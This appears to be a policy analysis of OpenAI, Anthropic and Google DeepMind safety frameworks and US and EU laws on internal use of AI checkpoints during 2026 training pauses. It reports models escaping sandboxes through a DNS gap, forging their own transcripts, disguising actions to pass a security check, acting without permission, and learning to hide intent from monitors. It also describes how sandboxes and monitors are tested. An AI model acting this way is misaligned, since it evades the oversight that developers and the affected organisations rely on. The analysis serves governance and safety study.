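Only the cybersecurity row has a specific rule for deploying a High model internally. OpenAI's reason is that a model skilled at hacking might get past sandboxes and monitors, and the company could then lose track of every other risk. For a model with dangerous biological knowledge, the framework requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, so access controls would be the main barrier to a malicious employee. That is reasonable if a few vetted researchers have the model, but much less so if thousands of people do.

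OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale", so a trial with 50 engineers might or might not count. If each engineer ran many agents, though, the model could do a great deal of work on real systems.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment is much better than the earlier version's single sentence on alignment. But it objects that the framework doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a number. Campos and colleagues' proposal, by contrast, starts from a stated annual probability of harm.

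OpenAI lists five claims a developer can use to meet the standard for protecting against a misaligned model: the model can't do the harm on its own, it has good values, it follows instructions, people and monitors reliably catch bad actions, or the system gives it no way to act. One or more of these is enough if it covers every plausible route to severe harm. A checkpoint might therefore qualify solely because it runs in a sandbox, but it would need a different argument if it ran on an engineer's laptop.

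OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a model's deployment conditions change so significantly that the old reports no longer reasonably apply. It also covers important agents deployed only internally, if they substantially advance the capability frontier. So if a company let staff keep using an existing checkpoint during a pause, then gave it internet access to help with repairs, it might have to assess the model again even though the weights hadn't changed.

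The rules for checkpoints still in training are looser. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, the company will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess. As the Olmo results showed, one checkpoint can be a poor guide to another from the same run. The framework also normally exempts a fine-tuned version of a model that didn't reach High from testing, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability. A short RL run could cause such an increase, but staff might only learn of it by running the skipped tests.

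### What "halt further development" covers

The April 2025 framework doesn't include the Critical standard a developer would have to meet to end the halt. Its appendix lists practices for High models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

By itself, the halt requirement is weak because OpenAI could meet it by specifying adequate safeguards in a document, without building them. Another rule mostly fixes this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is in development. A developer that followed both rules couldn't resume the run just by publishing a standard.

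It is harder to tell whether the halt would apply to a checkpoint that engineers are already using. The relevant section of the framework is headed "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", which suggests that staff use needs extra safeguards too. But its text requires safeguards "during development", and the instruction to halt mentions only development. If development means designing, training and fine-tuning a system, as Buhl and colleagues define it, engineers could keep using the checkpoint during the halt, provided the safeguards were good enough.

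That reading makes some sense for biological or hacking abilities, because further training could make the model more dangerous, and OpenAI could control the existing copy through access rules and monitoring. It defeats the purpose for self-improvement, because the danger OpenAI names in that category is a major acceleration of AI research, which internal use can cause without further training.

A company might also be late to recognise that a model has reached the self-improvement threshold. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it leads to a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and the faster pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks originally. If several months means three, the company could make as much progress as it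 would in 15 months at the 2024 pace before the second test confirmed that the model was Critical.

Until a model meets the fivefold test, it could still be rated High for self-improvement, and the specific guideline for that rating is security controls. METR's estimate that research speed doubled at Anthropic would fall far below the fivefold test, if the same test applied there. The framework therefore does little to restrain the kind of internal use that would do most to undo a long training pause.

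### The 2023 version and the promised rewrite

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), distinguished more sharply between release and training. Under it, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, then rated it again after applying safeguards. The company could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. A model still rated high after safeguards could therefore be trained further but not released. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked the separate thresholds.

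Under the 2025 version, OpenAI rates a model's ability first and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. This removed the 2023 version's fixed ceiling on the risk remaining after safeguards. A very capable model with excellent protection could have passed under either version, so the change is smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound. Fortune reported it as a loosening because OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with safeguards.

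Fortune also noted that OpenAI might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released or developed such a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing its own rules wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are demanding, but the clause isn't limited to releases, so OpenAI could in principle use it to relax safeguards on internal use of a model if a competitor was using a similar one more freely.

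By August 2026 OpenAI was treating the framework as out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI said in its announcement that it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework and bring together the safeguards for training and deployment.

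No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by the start of December. OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but it designated Astra as Critical on September 1 under the existing one. The company has instead set out new rules in separate posts about monitoring, containment, safety cases and the stages of access. Many of these rules are stricter than the framework. By November, for example, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which frontier models use tools. But an employee who wants to know whether a checkpoint can stay in use during a pause has to work out the answer from several documents, and the company may be able to change a rule in a blog post more easily than one in its main policy.

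### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

OpenAI's most detailed new rules are its late-September guidelines on the safety documentation a developer should have before continuing a frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about deploying a system. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training, which suits RL because an RL run can do damage before anyone deploys the model.

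The Indian Express describes three parts of the proposal: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training begins with the tasks and graders, because RL strengthens any trick that earns a high score. OpenAI therefore recommends that people and agents check the training data, and that graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. It also recommends that automated graders never see the model's chain of thought, because a model penalised for writing down a bad intention might learn to stop writing it down, which would make the monitors less useful.

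Containment covers the sandbox and the research systems around it. Monitoring means watching the run live for misaligned actions, with an alert that pages someone on call and automatically pauses the run before it does harm. OpenAI also wants transcripts in tamper-proof storage, such as accounts that let a program write a record but not edit it afterwards. This is an obvious precaution, since some agents put false entries in their own transcripts during the July attack.

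According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by thezvi, the proposal also says that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve a run, and it includes requirements for pausing a run and rolling it back. He thinks the full list would be a big improvement if OpenAI carries it out, but doubts that it would be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wants blocked attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents, because otherwise a good sandbox could make a badly behaved model look safe by stopping every attempt.

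Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that OpenAI should do RL only if it can guarantee that the training won't interfere with other people's systems. He thinks OpenAI instead assumes that RL must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Few industries can give such a guarantee, but his objection is stronger for RL than for most risky engineering because the organisations that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into hadn't agreed to any risk.

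The guidelines apply to RL training and exclude internal and external deployment. If a reviewer halts a run because the monitor missed too many bad actions, the guidelines specify what to fix before training resumes, but not whether engineers with last week's checkpoint should stop using it, even though the same monitor may be watching their agents.

OpenAI has since filled part of this gap with Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the system covers tests and data-processing jobs as well as RL experiments, and that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside it. OpenAI therefore controls inference in the research stage much as it controls training, though Control Room may still not cover an engineer's coding agent.

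### Testing the sandbox with a checkpoint from the run

In one of its containment guidelines, OpenAI advises developers to attack their own sandboxes, research systems and network perimeter "using checkpoints from frontier training runs, subject to a safety analysis", according to The Indian Express. It also advises them to test every service the model could access during training, such as a stored copy of web pages.

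The developer needs an attacker about as capable as the model in training, and the most similar one available is a recent checkpoint of the same model. If the documentation for continuing a run must include the results of such an attack, the developer can't resume training under a pause that bans all inference with the checkpoint. For now, these are guidelines that OpenAI expects to revise, so they bind only developers that adopt them as rules.

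In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described tests of this kind run by its strongest models. The attacking agents escaped from virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The last finding is especially useful because communication between agents had made the July attack much worse. Staff might have taken far longer to find the same weaknesses by hand.

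The developer has to test the sandbox by running the checkpoint in it, before knowing whether the sandbox works. This is presumably why OpenAI also requires a safety analysis. The 2025 framework suggests one way to reduce the risk, which OpenAI calls a canary evaluation. Testers give the model a version of the security controls that is easier to break. If the model can't break it, there is some reason to think the real controls will hold, and if it can, the developer is warned before risking anything important. The developer could also begin with an older checkpoint and keep the test machines physically disconnected from the internet and the rest of the company.

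A sandbox can pass its test and still let some agents escape during a very large run. Suppose agents told to escape make 10,000 attempts and all fail. By the rule of thumb used earlier for OpenAI's honeypots, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If one in 10,000 rollouts attempted to escape, a run of 100 million rollouts, about as many as Beam's, would contain 10,000 attempts. At that success rate, about three would succeed. The model may also become more capable during the run than the checkpoint that tested the sandbox, so the developer should repeat the test with later checkpoints and use monitoring to catch what the tests miss.

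The same argument gives little support to ordinary internal use. An attack on a sandbox requires a small team, an isolated environment and close supervision, but the rest of the company's engineers don't need access to the checkpoint.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In an older edition of its comparison, METR found that all three early company policies it examined set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards weren't sufficient.

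Anthropic has since weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

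The change makes the decision to continue a run depend partly on competitors' progress, which has nothing to do with the model itself. The motive is understandable, since a rival with worse safeguards might carry on during a pause. But a company could treat two identical checkpoints differently because a competitor released a better model in between. When several companies are close together, as they were for much of 2026, none may have a significant lead, and then none would meet the condition for pausing.

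The new policy relies heavily on published roadmaps and risk reports, such as the August report that METR reviewed. Publishing these can expose a weak argument, but they don't by themselves establish when an engineer should stop using a model. The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November is more definite, but it applies only to using a new model for capability research.

Anthropic's earlier policy required something closer to a safety case. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), which compared company policies before Anthropic rewrote its own, quotes a commitment to develop an "affirmative case" on models that might pursue misaligned goals. Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Such a case would be as relevant to a model used only by employees as to one for customers, because a misaligned model can do harm wherever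 it has access.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds, which are test results that suggest a model is approaching a dangerous ability. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan. In September 2025, the company announced that it would extend its safety case reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. It said it was doing this because such deployments can also pose a risk.

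The extension addresses a weakness in OpenAI's framework, which requires little more than security controls for a model rated High in self-improvement. AI research is also the most important internal use to review during a training pause. But the extension shares a limitation with OpenAI's cybersecurity rule, because a developer could decide that a trial with one research team is too small to count. One team running thousands of agents could speed up research more than a whole company that uses the model occasionally.

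### Gaps in coverage and the power to overrule

| Policy | Main gap during a pause | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Evaluations and small internal deployments | The CEO or someone the CEO designates; the board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI's RL guidelines (2026) | Internal and external deployment | Senior leaders for research and safety |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No firm duty to pause when rivals are close | In the 2025 version, high-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
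| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Smaller internal deployments | Internal councils review and approve response plans |

OpenAI's framework leaves a gap around evaluations, which matters because the July attack happened during one. The framework organises its reports around deployments, and a hacking test in a sandbox isn't obviously a deployment. It also makes such tests riskier in one respect, by calling for what is in effect a helpful-only version of the model so that testers can measure its full ability. After the attack, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for evaluations that give its stronger models tools. OpenAI says its separate Frontier Governance Framework, written with legal requirements in mind, covers internal deployment only "in some cases".

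Capability thresholds can also miss a model that behaves worse without becoming much more capable. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. None of the High or Critical thresholds measures honesty. OpenAI cancelled the release anyway, and hoped to do further RL on the same base model. This plan was reasonable, since more training might remove the faults, but it leaves open what employees should do with the faulty version in the meantime.

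OpenAI's CEO can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. OpenAI states that its Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the policy.

The RL guidelines are stricter as written, because any senior reviewer can veto a run. It isn't clear that a veto would bind the CEO, who has the final say under the older framework. The reviewers also may not be fully independent of one another. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that the safety teams would answer to a new vice president in charge of both research and safety. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said this would give safety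 staff an earlier and more direct role in important decisions. That helps if they previously saw a model only shortly before launch. But the person responsible for a late research project may also manage the people who can stop it. Thezvi would also let the board and members of the technical staff block a run, so that the power isn't limited to one level of management.

*All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* lists only internal bodies, including the AGI Safety Council, as approving response plans at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent because it helps choose the board, but sending a case to the trust does not give it a veto.

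Competition weakens all of these arrangements, and OpenAI now argues for common standards to address this. According to InfoCom, OpenAI presents its November proposal for capability limits as a way to keep developing models without penalising more cautious companies, but leaves open how to enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Common rules could remove the reason for OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's condition about its lead, but only if they also covered models that companies keep internal.

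Of these policies, OpenAI's gives the board the clearest power to overrule management. The board can demand reports, reverse a decision and order a different course. This power works best for releases, which management usually plans well in advance. A decision to leave a checkpoint running during a pause may take a few hours and involve no announcement, and the board can't reverse it unless someone tells the directors the checkpoint is still in use.

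## What the law requires before release

OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the company's safety advisers, but he must still follow the law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws mostly require disclosure, such as a published safety plan or a report to a public office. Whether a duty applies to an unfinished model depends on what triggers the duty, which can be the size of the training run, use by the developer's own staff, or an offer to customers.

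| Law | Training | Internal use | Offering the model to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A company is covered once it starts a run meant to exceed 10²⁶ operations | Safety plan must cover it; regular summaries to the state | Public report on the model |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in California | Public report on the model |
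| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in New York | Regular summaries; safety plan and audit from 2028 | Public report on the model |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission at 10²⁵ operations | Disputed | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports |

### When a checkpoint becomes a frontier model

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Fine-tuning and RL count towards the total, so a model can pass the threshold after pretraining ends. The Act doesn't specify whether the computation for rollouts counts. By the usual rule of thumb, rollouts are about a quarter of the operations in RL, so including them could determine whether the Act covers a model near the threshold.

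New York and Illinois use the same figure. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" under California law when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. The model seems to become a frontier model only once training has passed that figure, because the definition is in the past tense.

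Suppose a 100-day training run on fixed hardware will use 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It will pass the EU's threshold on day 5 and the states' threshold on day 50. If the developer pauses the run on day 40 and gives its staff the latest checkpoint, that checkpoint will have taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The company is already a frontier developer, but the state rules on internal use of frontier models probably don't cover this checkpoint. They would cover it from the first day if the run had started from an existing frontier model, because the computation used to train that model also counts.

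### Internal use in California

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. Employees are presumably not third parties, so a company that opens a checkpoint to its whole workforce hasn't deployed it under the Act, though it has under the broader definition that Buhl and colleagues use. The Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, so internal use alone never makes that report due.

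Internal use has its own rules, which apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The State of California requires each of them to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This is a safety plan that must describe, among other things:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
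- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight
- how it protects unreleased weights from tampering or transfer by insiders and outsiders
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model, so the definition covers a stored checkpoint that nobody is running.

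The Act doesn't define "extensively". It also requires a company to describe its approach but sets no minimum standard, so a framework could let one manager approve internal use in an afternoon. The requirement matters mainly because the company must follow whatever it publishes. If a company promises in its framework to suspend internal use after a serious alert and then doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. But the risk of a penalty gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. A company can also weaken its framework later, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

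Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The Act doesn't require the office to respond. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the clause that lets the office pass incident reports to the governor or the federal government doesn't mention them. Some secrecy is sensible, since an account of how a model evades monitoring could help an attacker. Three months is long compared with the pauses of 2026, so a developer could halt a run, have its staff use the checkpoint for six weeks and resume training before the next summary was due.

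A developer must report a "critical safety incident" sooner, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident in the definition require that someone has already died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

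OpenAI's long-horizon model might meet the first part of that description because it disguised its actions to get past a security check, although it told the user what it was doing. But the model was trying to read other systems' solutions to a problem, and it is much less clear that this showed a greater risk of mass casualties. The July attack on Hugging Face raises the same difficulty, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. In both cases, the developer would be the first to decide whether it had anything to report.

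### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) takes most of its definitions from California law, including the definition of "deploy", which excludes internal use.

New York is stricter in several ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule. The office that receives the summaries can pass them to other government bodies, including the attorney general. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

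The RAISE Act regulates training directly in one narrow respect. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must name the company, its main owners and people the state can contact, but it doesn't have to cover what the model can do or how safe it is.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes its law as the third of its kind and the first to require independent safety audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies to have a framework and an annual audit from January 1, 2028. The clauses on internal-use summaries and 72-hour incident reports have no later start date, so they appear to apply a year earlier, when the Act takes effect. During 2027, Illinois may therefore receive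 summaries of internal risk from companies that don't yet need a framework.

The audits will cover the framework's provisions on internal use, but the drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of released models. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, and it isn't clear how long that is for a model that only employees ever use.

### Internal use under the EU AI Act

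In the EU, most duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a trial on a company's live systems might fall outside it.

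The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Article 52 also requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law), developers can know before training finishes that a model will reach the threshold, because they allocate chips in advance. In the 100-day example, the two weeks would probably start before the training run.

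The duty to notify under the EU AI Act falls on providers, which the Act defines partly by what they put on the market or into service. A company that never intends to offer the model in the EU could argue that it isn't a provider, but one that expects to release it there eventually would be unwise to delay notifying.

The argument that the Act covers internal use relies on the term "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the developer's own use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) combines this definition with the Act's provisions on scope and concludes that internal deployment in the EU may trigger obligations. But the term applies to AI systems, such as a coding agent, while the duties on systemic risk apply to the model inside the system.

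Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

It is unclear which side of that line a company's engineers are on. If they use the checkpoint to write the code that runs a public chatbot, their work is arguably essential to a service. The company could reply that the engineers could do this work without the checkpoint, so using it isn't essential. If they only use it to compare training methods, the exception probably applies, and the research exemption may too. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides and calls the question open. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but can't create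 a duty by itself, so a court may have to settle the question.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act, and its safety and security chapter contains further commitments that apply before release. Companies that sign the chapter agree to adopt a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. They also agree to run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at points that can depend on training computation, the stage of development or who has access, and to continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

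That last commitment comes closest of anything in these texts to a rule for a checkpoint during a pause, because it requires the developer to justify using the model as well as training it further. Its weakness is that the developer decides what is acceptable. The Code also can't extend the Act to a model the Act doesn't cover.

### How OpenAI reads its duties

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets these laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety policy. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. Its processes cover external deployments, but they cover internal ones only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model evades oversight.

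That looks narrower than California's wording. SB 53 requires a framework to deal with catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk of circumvention, so circumvention is only one example. An employee who used a helpful-only checkpoint to design a biological weapon would also create a catastrophic risk, even though the model hadn't circumvented anything.

OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which internal cases it covers, so an employee couldn't use it to find out whether a given checkpoint is included. Its definition of systemic risk does cover the development, storage and use of models. The framework also includes measures against insiders, such as screening staff, requiring several people to approve access to unreleased weights, and sandboxing models by default.

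The framework also doesn't state that OpenAI would stop training a model or using it internally if its assessment finds too much risk, though OpenAI won't deploy such a model without further safeguards. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for "continued development and internal use". The framework is similarly loose about light evaluations, which OpenAI "may" run "from time to time", such as when it releases an updated model or sees signs that a model's risk has changed. It doesn't mention the training milestones that the Code suggests.

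California penalises a large developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose. If OpenAI broke a stricter promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, it might not violate that clause. But the attorney general might still be able to rely on the Act's separate ban on materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

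### The White House accord

US federal policy on internal use is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so it places no legal duty on the companies.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's text, under which the controls apply "during training and deployment". It is unclear whether staff use counts as deployment. The companies also promise that their models will not "hack or access technical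 systems in unintended ways". This would cover break-ins like those of July, which happened during evaluations, but the accord sets no penalty for breaking the promise.

### A worked example: 500 employees and a paused successor

Suppose it is February 2027. A large developer in San Francisco has an unreleased checkpoint that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Every day 500 employees, including some in New York, Chicago and Dublin, use it to write code. The company was also training a successor from scratch, but paused the run at 4 × 10²⁵ operations because the new model had tampered with a monitor.

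| Duty | Does it apply to the checkpoint? |
|---|---|
| Public transparency report | No, until the company offers the model to others |
| Published framework that covers internal use | Yes in California and New York; from 2028 in Illinois |
| Review of safeguards before extensive internal use | Very probably in California and New York, though neither defines "extensively" |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Yes in California, and probably in New York and Illinois |
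| Disclosure statement | Probably in New York and Illinois |
| Notice to the European Commission | Yes if the company plans to offer the model in the EU; otherwise unclear |
| EU duties on systemic risk | Unclear |
| White House accord | No legal duty |

Whether the New York and Illinois laws apply depends on where the model operates. Crowell & Moring summarizes all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. An unreleased model has no customers there, so its only users would be employees. If they give it work from an office in New York, the model is arguably operating partly in the state, even if the chips are in Texas. The company could avoid the uncertainty by filing the statements, which cost little, or by giving access only to staff in California.

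The pause doesn't change any of the answers. No law in the table requires the company to report that it has stopped training, or to review the checkpoint again because its successor misbehaved. But if the company's framework promises such a review, skipping it would violate California and New York law.

Tampering by the successor, the model that caused the pause, may not be reportable either. At 4 × 10²⁵ training operations, the successor is over the EU threshold but probably not yet a frontier model under the state laws, whose definition of a critical safety incident covers only frontier models. California and Illinois encourage reports about models trained with less compute but don't require them. However, if the older checkpoint that staff are using tampered with a monitor while writing code, the company might have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15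 days.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so few of the 500 employees would have it. An engineer without those duties who noticed that the checkpoint was evading its monitor would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Whether an authority can order a stop

None of the three state laws lets an official order a company to stop using or training a model. The attorneys general can only sue for money, up to $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same figures for Illinois as for New York. SB 53 allows injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

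The disclosure statement rule in New York and Illinois is worded as a ban on unregistered development and use, but a company can comply by filing a form and paying its share of the state's costs. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so a court might still stop a dangerous activity under those duties.

These penalties are small compared with the value of internal use. If each of the 500 employees used $600 worth of inference a day, roughly what the median OpenAI researcher used in August, the total would be $300,000 a day at customer prices. A $1 million penalty would equal a little over three days of that use. In New York, the penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day.

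The European Commission has stronger powers over models that the AI Act covers. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal and recall apply to models already on the market. A request to reduce a serious risk might include limits on internal use, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act covers the checkpoint. The Act does not expressly allow the Commission to halt a training run.

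It is reasonable to object to giving state offices the power to stop internal use, because an emergency services office may have nobody who can judge within hours whether an agent's behaviour is dangerous, and a hasty order could take away a tool that the company needs for repairs. California's legislature chose to rely mainly on transparency, and acknowledged that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". As a result, officials could learn from a quarterly summary that 500 people were using a model that regularly evaded its monitors, and have no power under SB 53 to make them stop.

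## What the pauses of 2026 stopped and what they left running

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused work in 2026 and decided for themselves what to stop. Their announcements are the main evidence of what they chose, but these are often vague, especially about whether staff could keep using existing checkpoints.

OpenAI paused work in July and again in September. Anthropic paused some tests and some RL during the summer. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which left the company with a model it didn't trust enough to sell.

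### OpenAI in July and August

OpenAI began by pausing inference immediately after the Hugging Face breach. The pause, which it explained on August 18, covered frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Much of its RL must have stopped too, because a model can't complete a coding rollout without running code. The stated scope didn't include jobs in which a model only wrote text.

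The company fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the stopped jobs one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while engineers had to change others first. Reviewing jobs individually takes more work than lifting a ban on a fixed date, but low-risk jobs don't have to wait for the most dangerous ones.

OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". Read literally, that wording excludes research models the company never planned to release, including the one mainly responsible for the July attack. The omission may not have mattered much, because OpenAI had quarantined that model's weights and had also restricted tools for research models. It would have been serious if OpenAI had only paused RL.

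The largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's August post suggests that smaller runs and evaluations continued throughout. But on September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain frontier training for two weeks and "then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls", so some small runs on the newest models may have stopped too.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, which was 39 days after it shut down the service that ran its training environments. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. If OpenAI had considered only large runs dangerous, it would have resumed the smaller ones first. It didn't explain the order, but it had made security requirements a condition for resuming, and its engineers may simply have prepared the environment for the most valuable run sooner.

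It is unclear whether the large run had produced any checkpoints before the pause. OpenAI called it a "planned" run in August, but said in September that it had "restarted" the run. If the run hadn't begun before the pause, staff had no checkpoints from it to use.

Astra's hacking ability was a separate reason for the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. According to Axios, this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of its hacking ability.

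From then on, the scope depended on the model as well as its tools. OpenAI's strictest security requirements applied to any job that used Astra or a model specialised in hacking, and to all other hacking-related work.

Axios reported later that month that OpenAI insisted its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach. The reason for a pause affects when it can end. Engineers can repair a breached cluster and reopen it, but the repair doesn't remove Astra's hacking ability, so the extra safeguards have to stay.

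Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. Engineers' coding agents seem to have kept running too, since OpenAI's researchers were still relying heavily on agents in mid-August. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for leaving the coding agents running, because those agents already had the monitoring that the July evaluation lacked.

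### The escape on September 20

In August OpenAI described new network controls designed so that breaking into one job or supporting service wouldn't by itself let a model reach the internet. On September 20 a model got out through a single misconfigured service.

In an RL run, the model's task was to find information about a person who had written a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it looked for another route, found the gap in DNS filtering and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Most of the questions were about the task, but in a few the model asked how to get wider access to the web.

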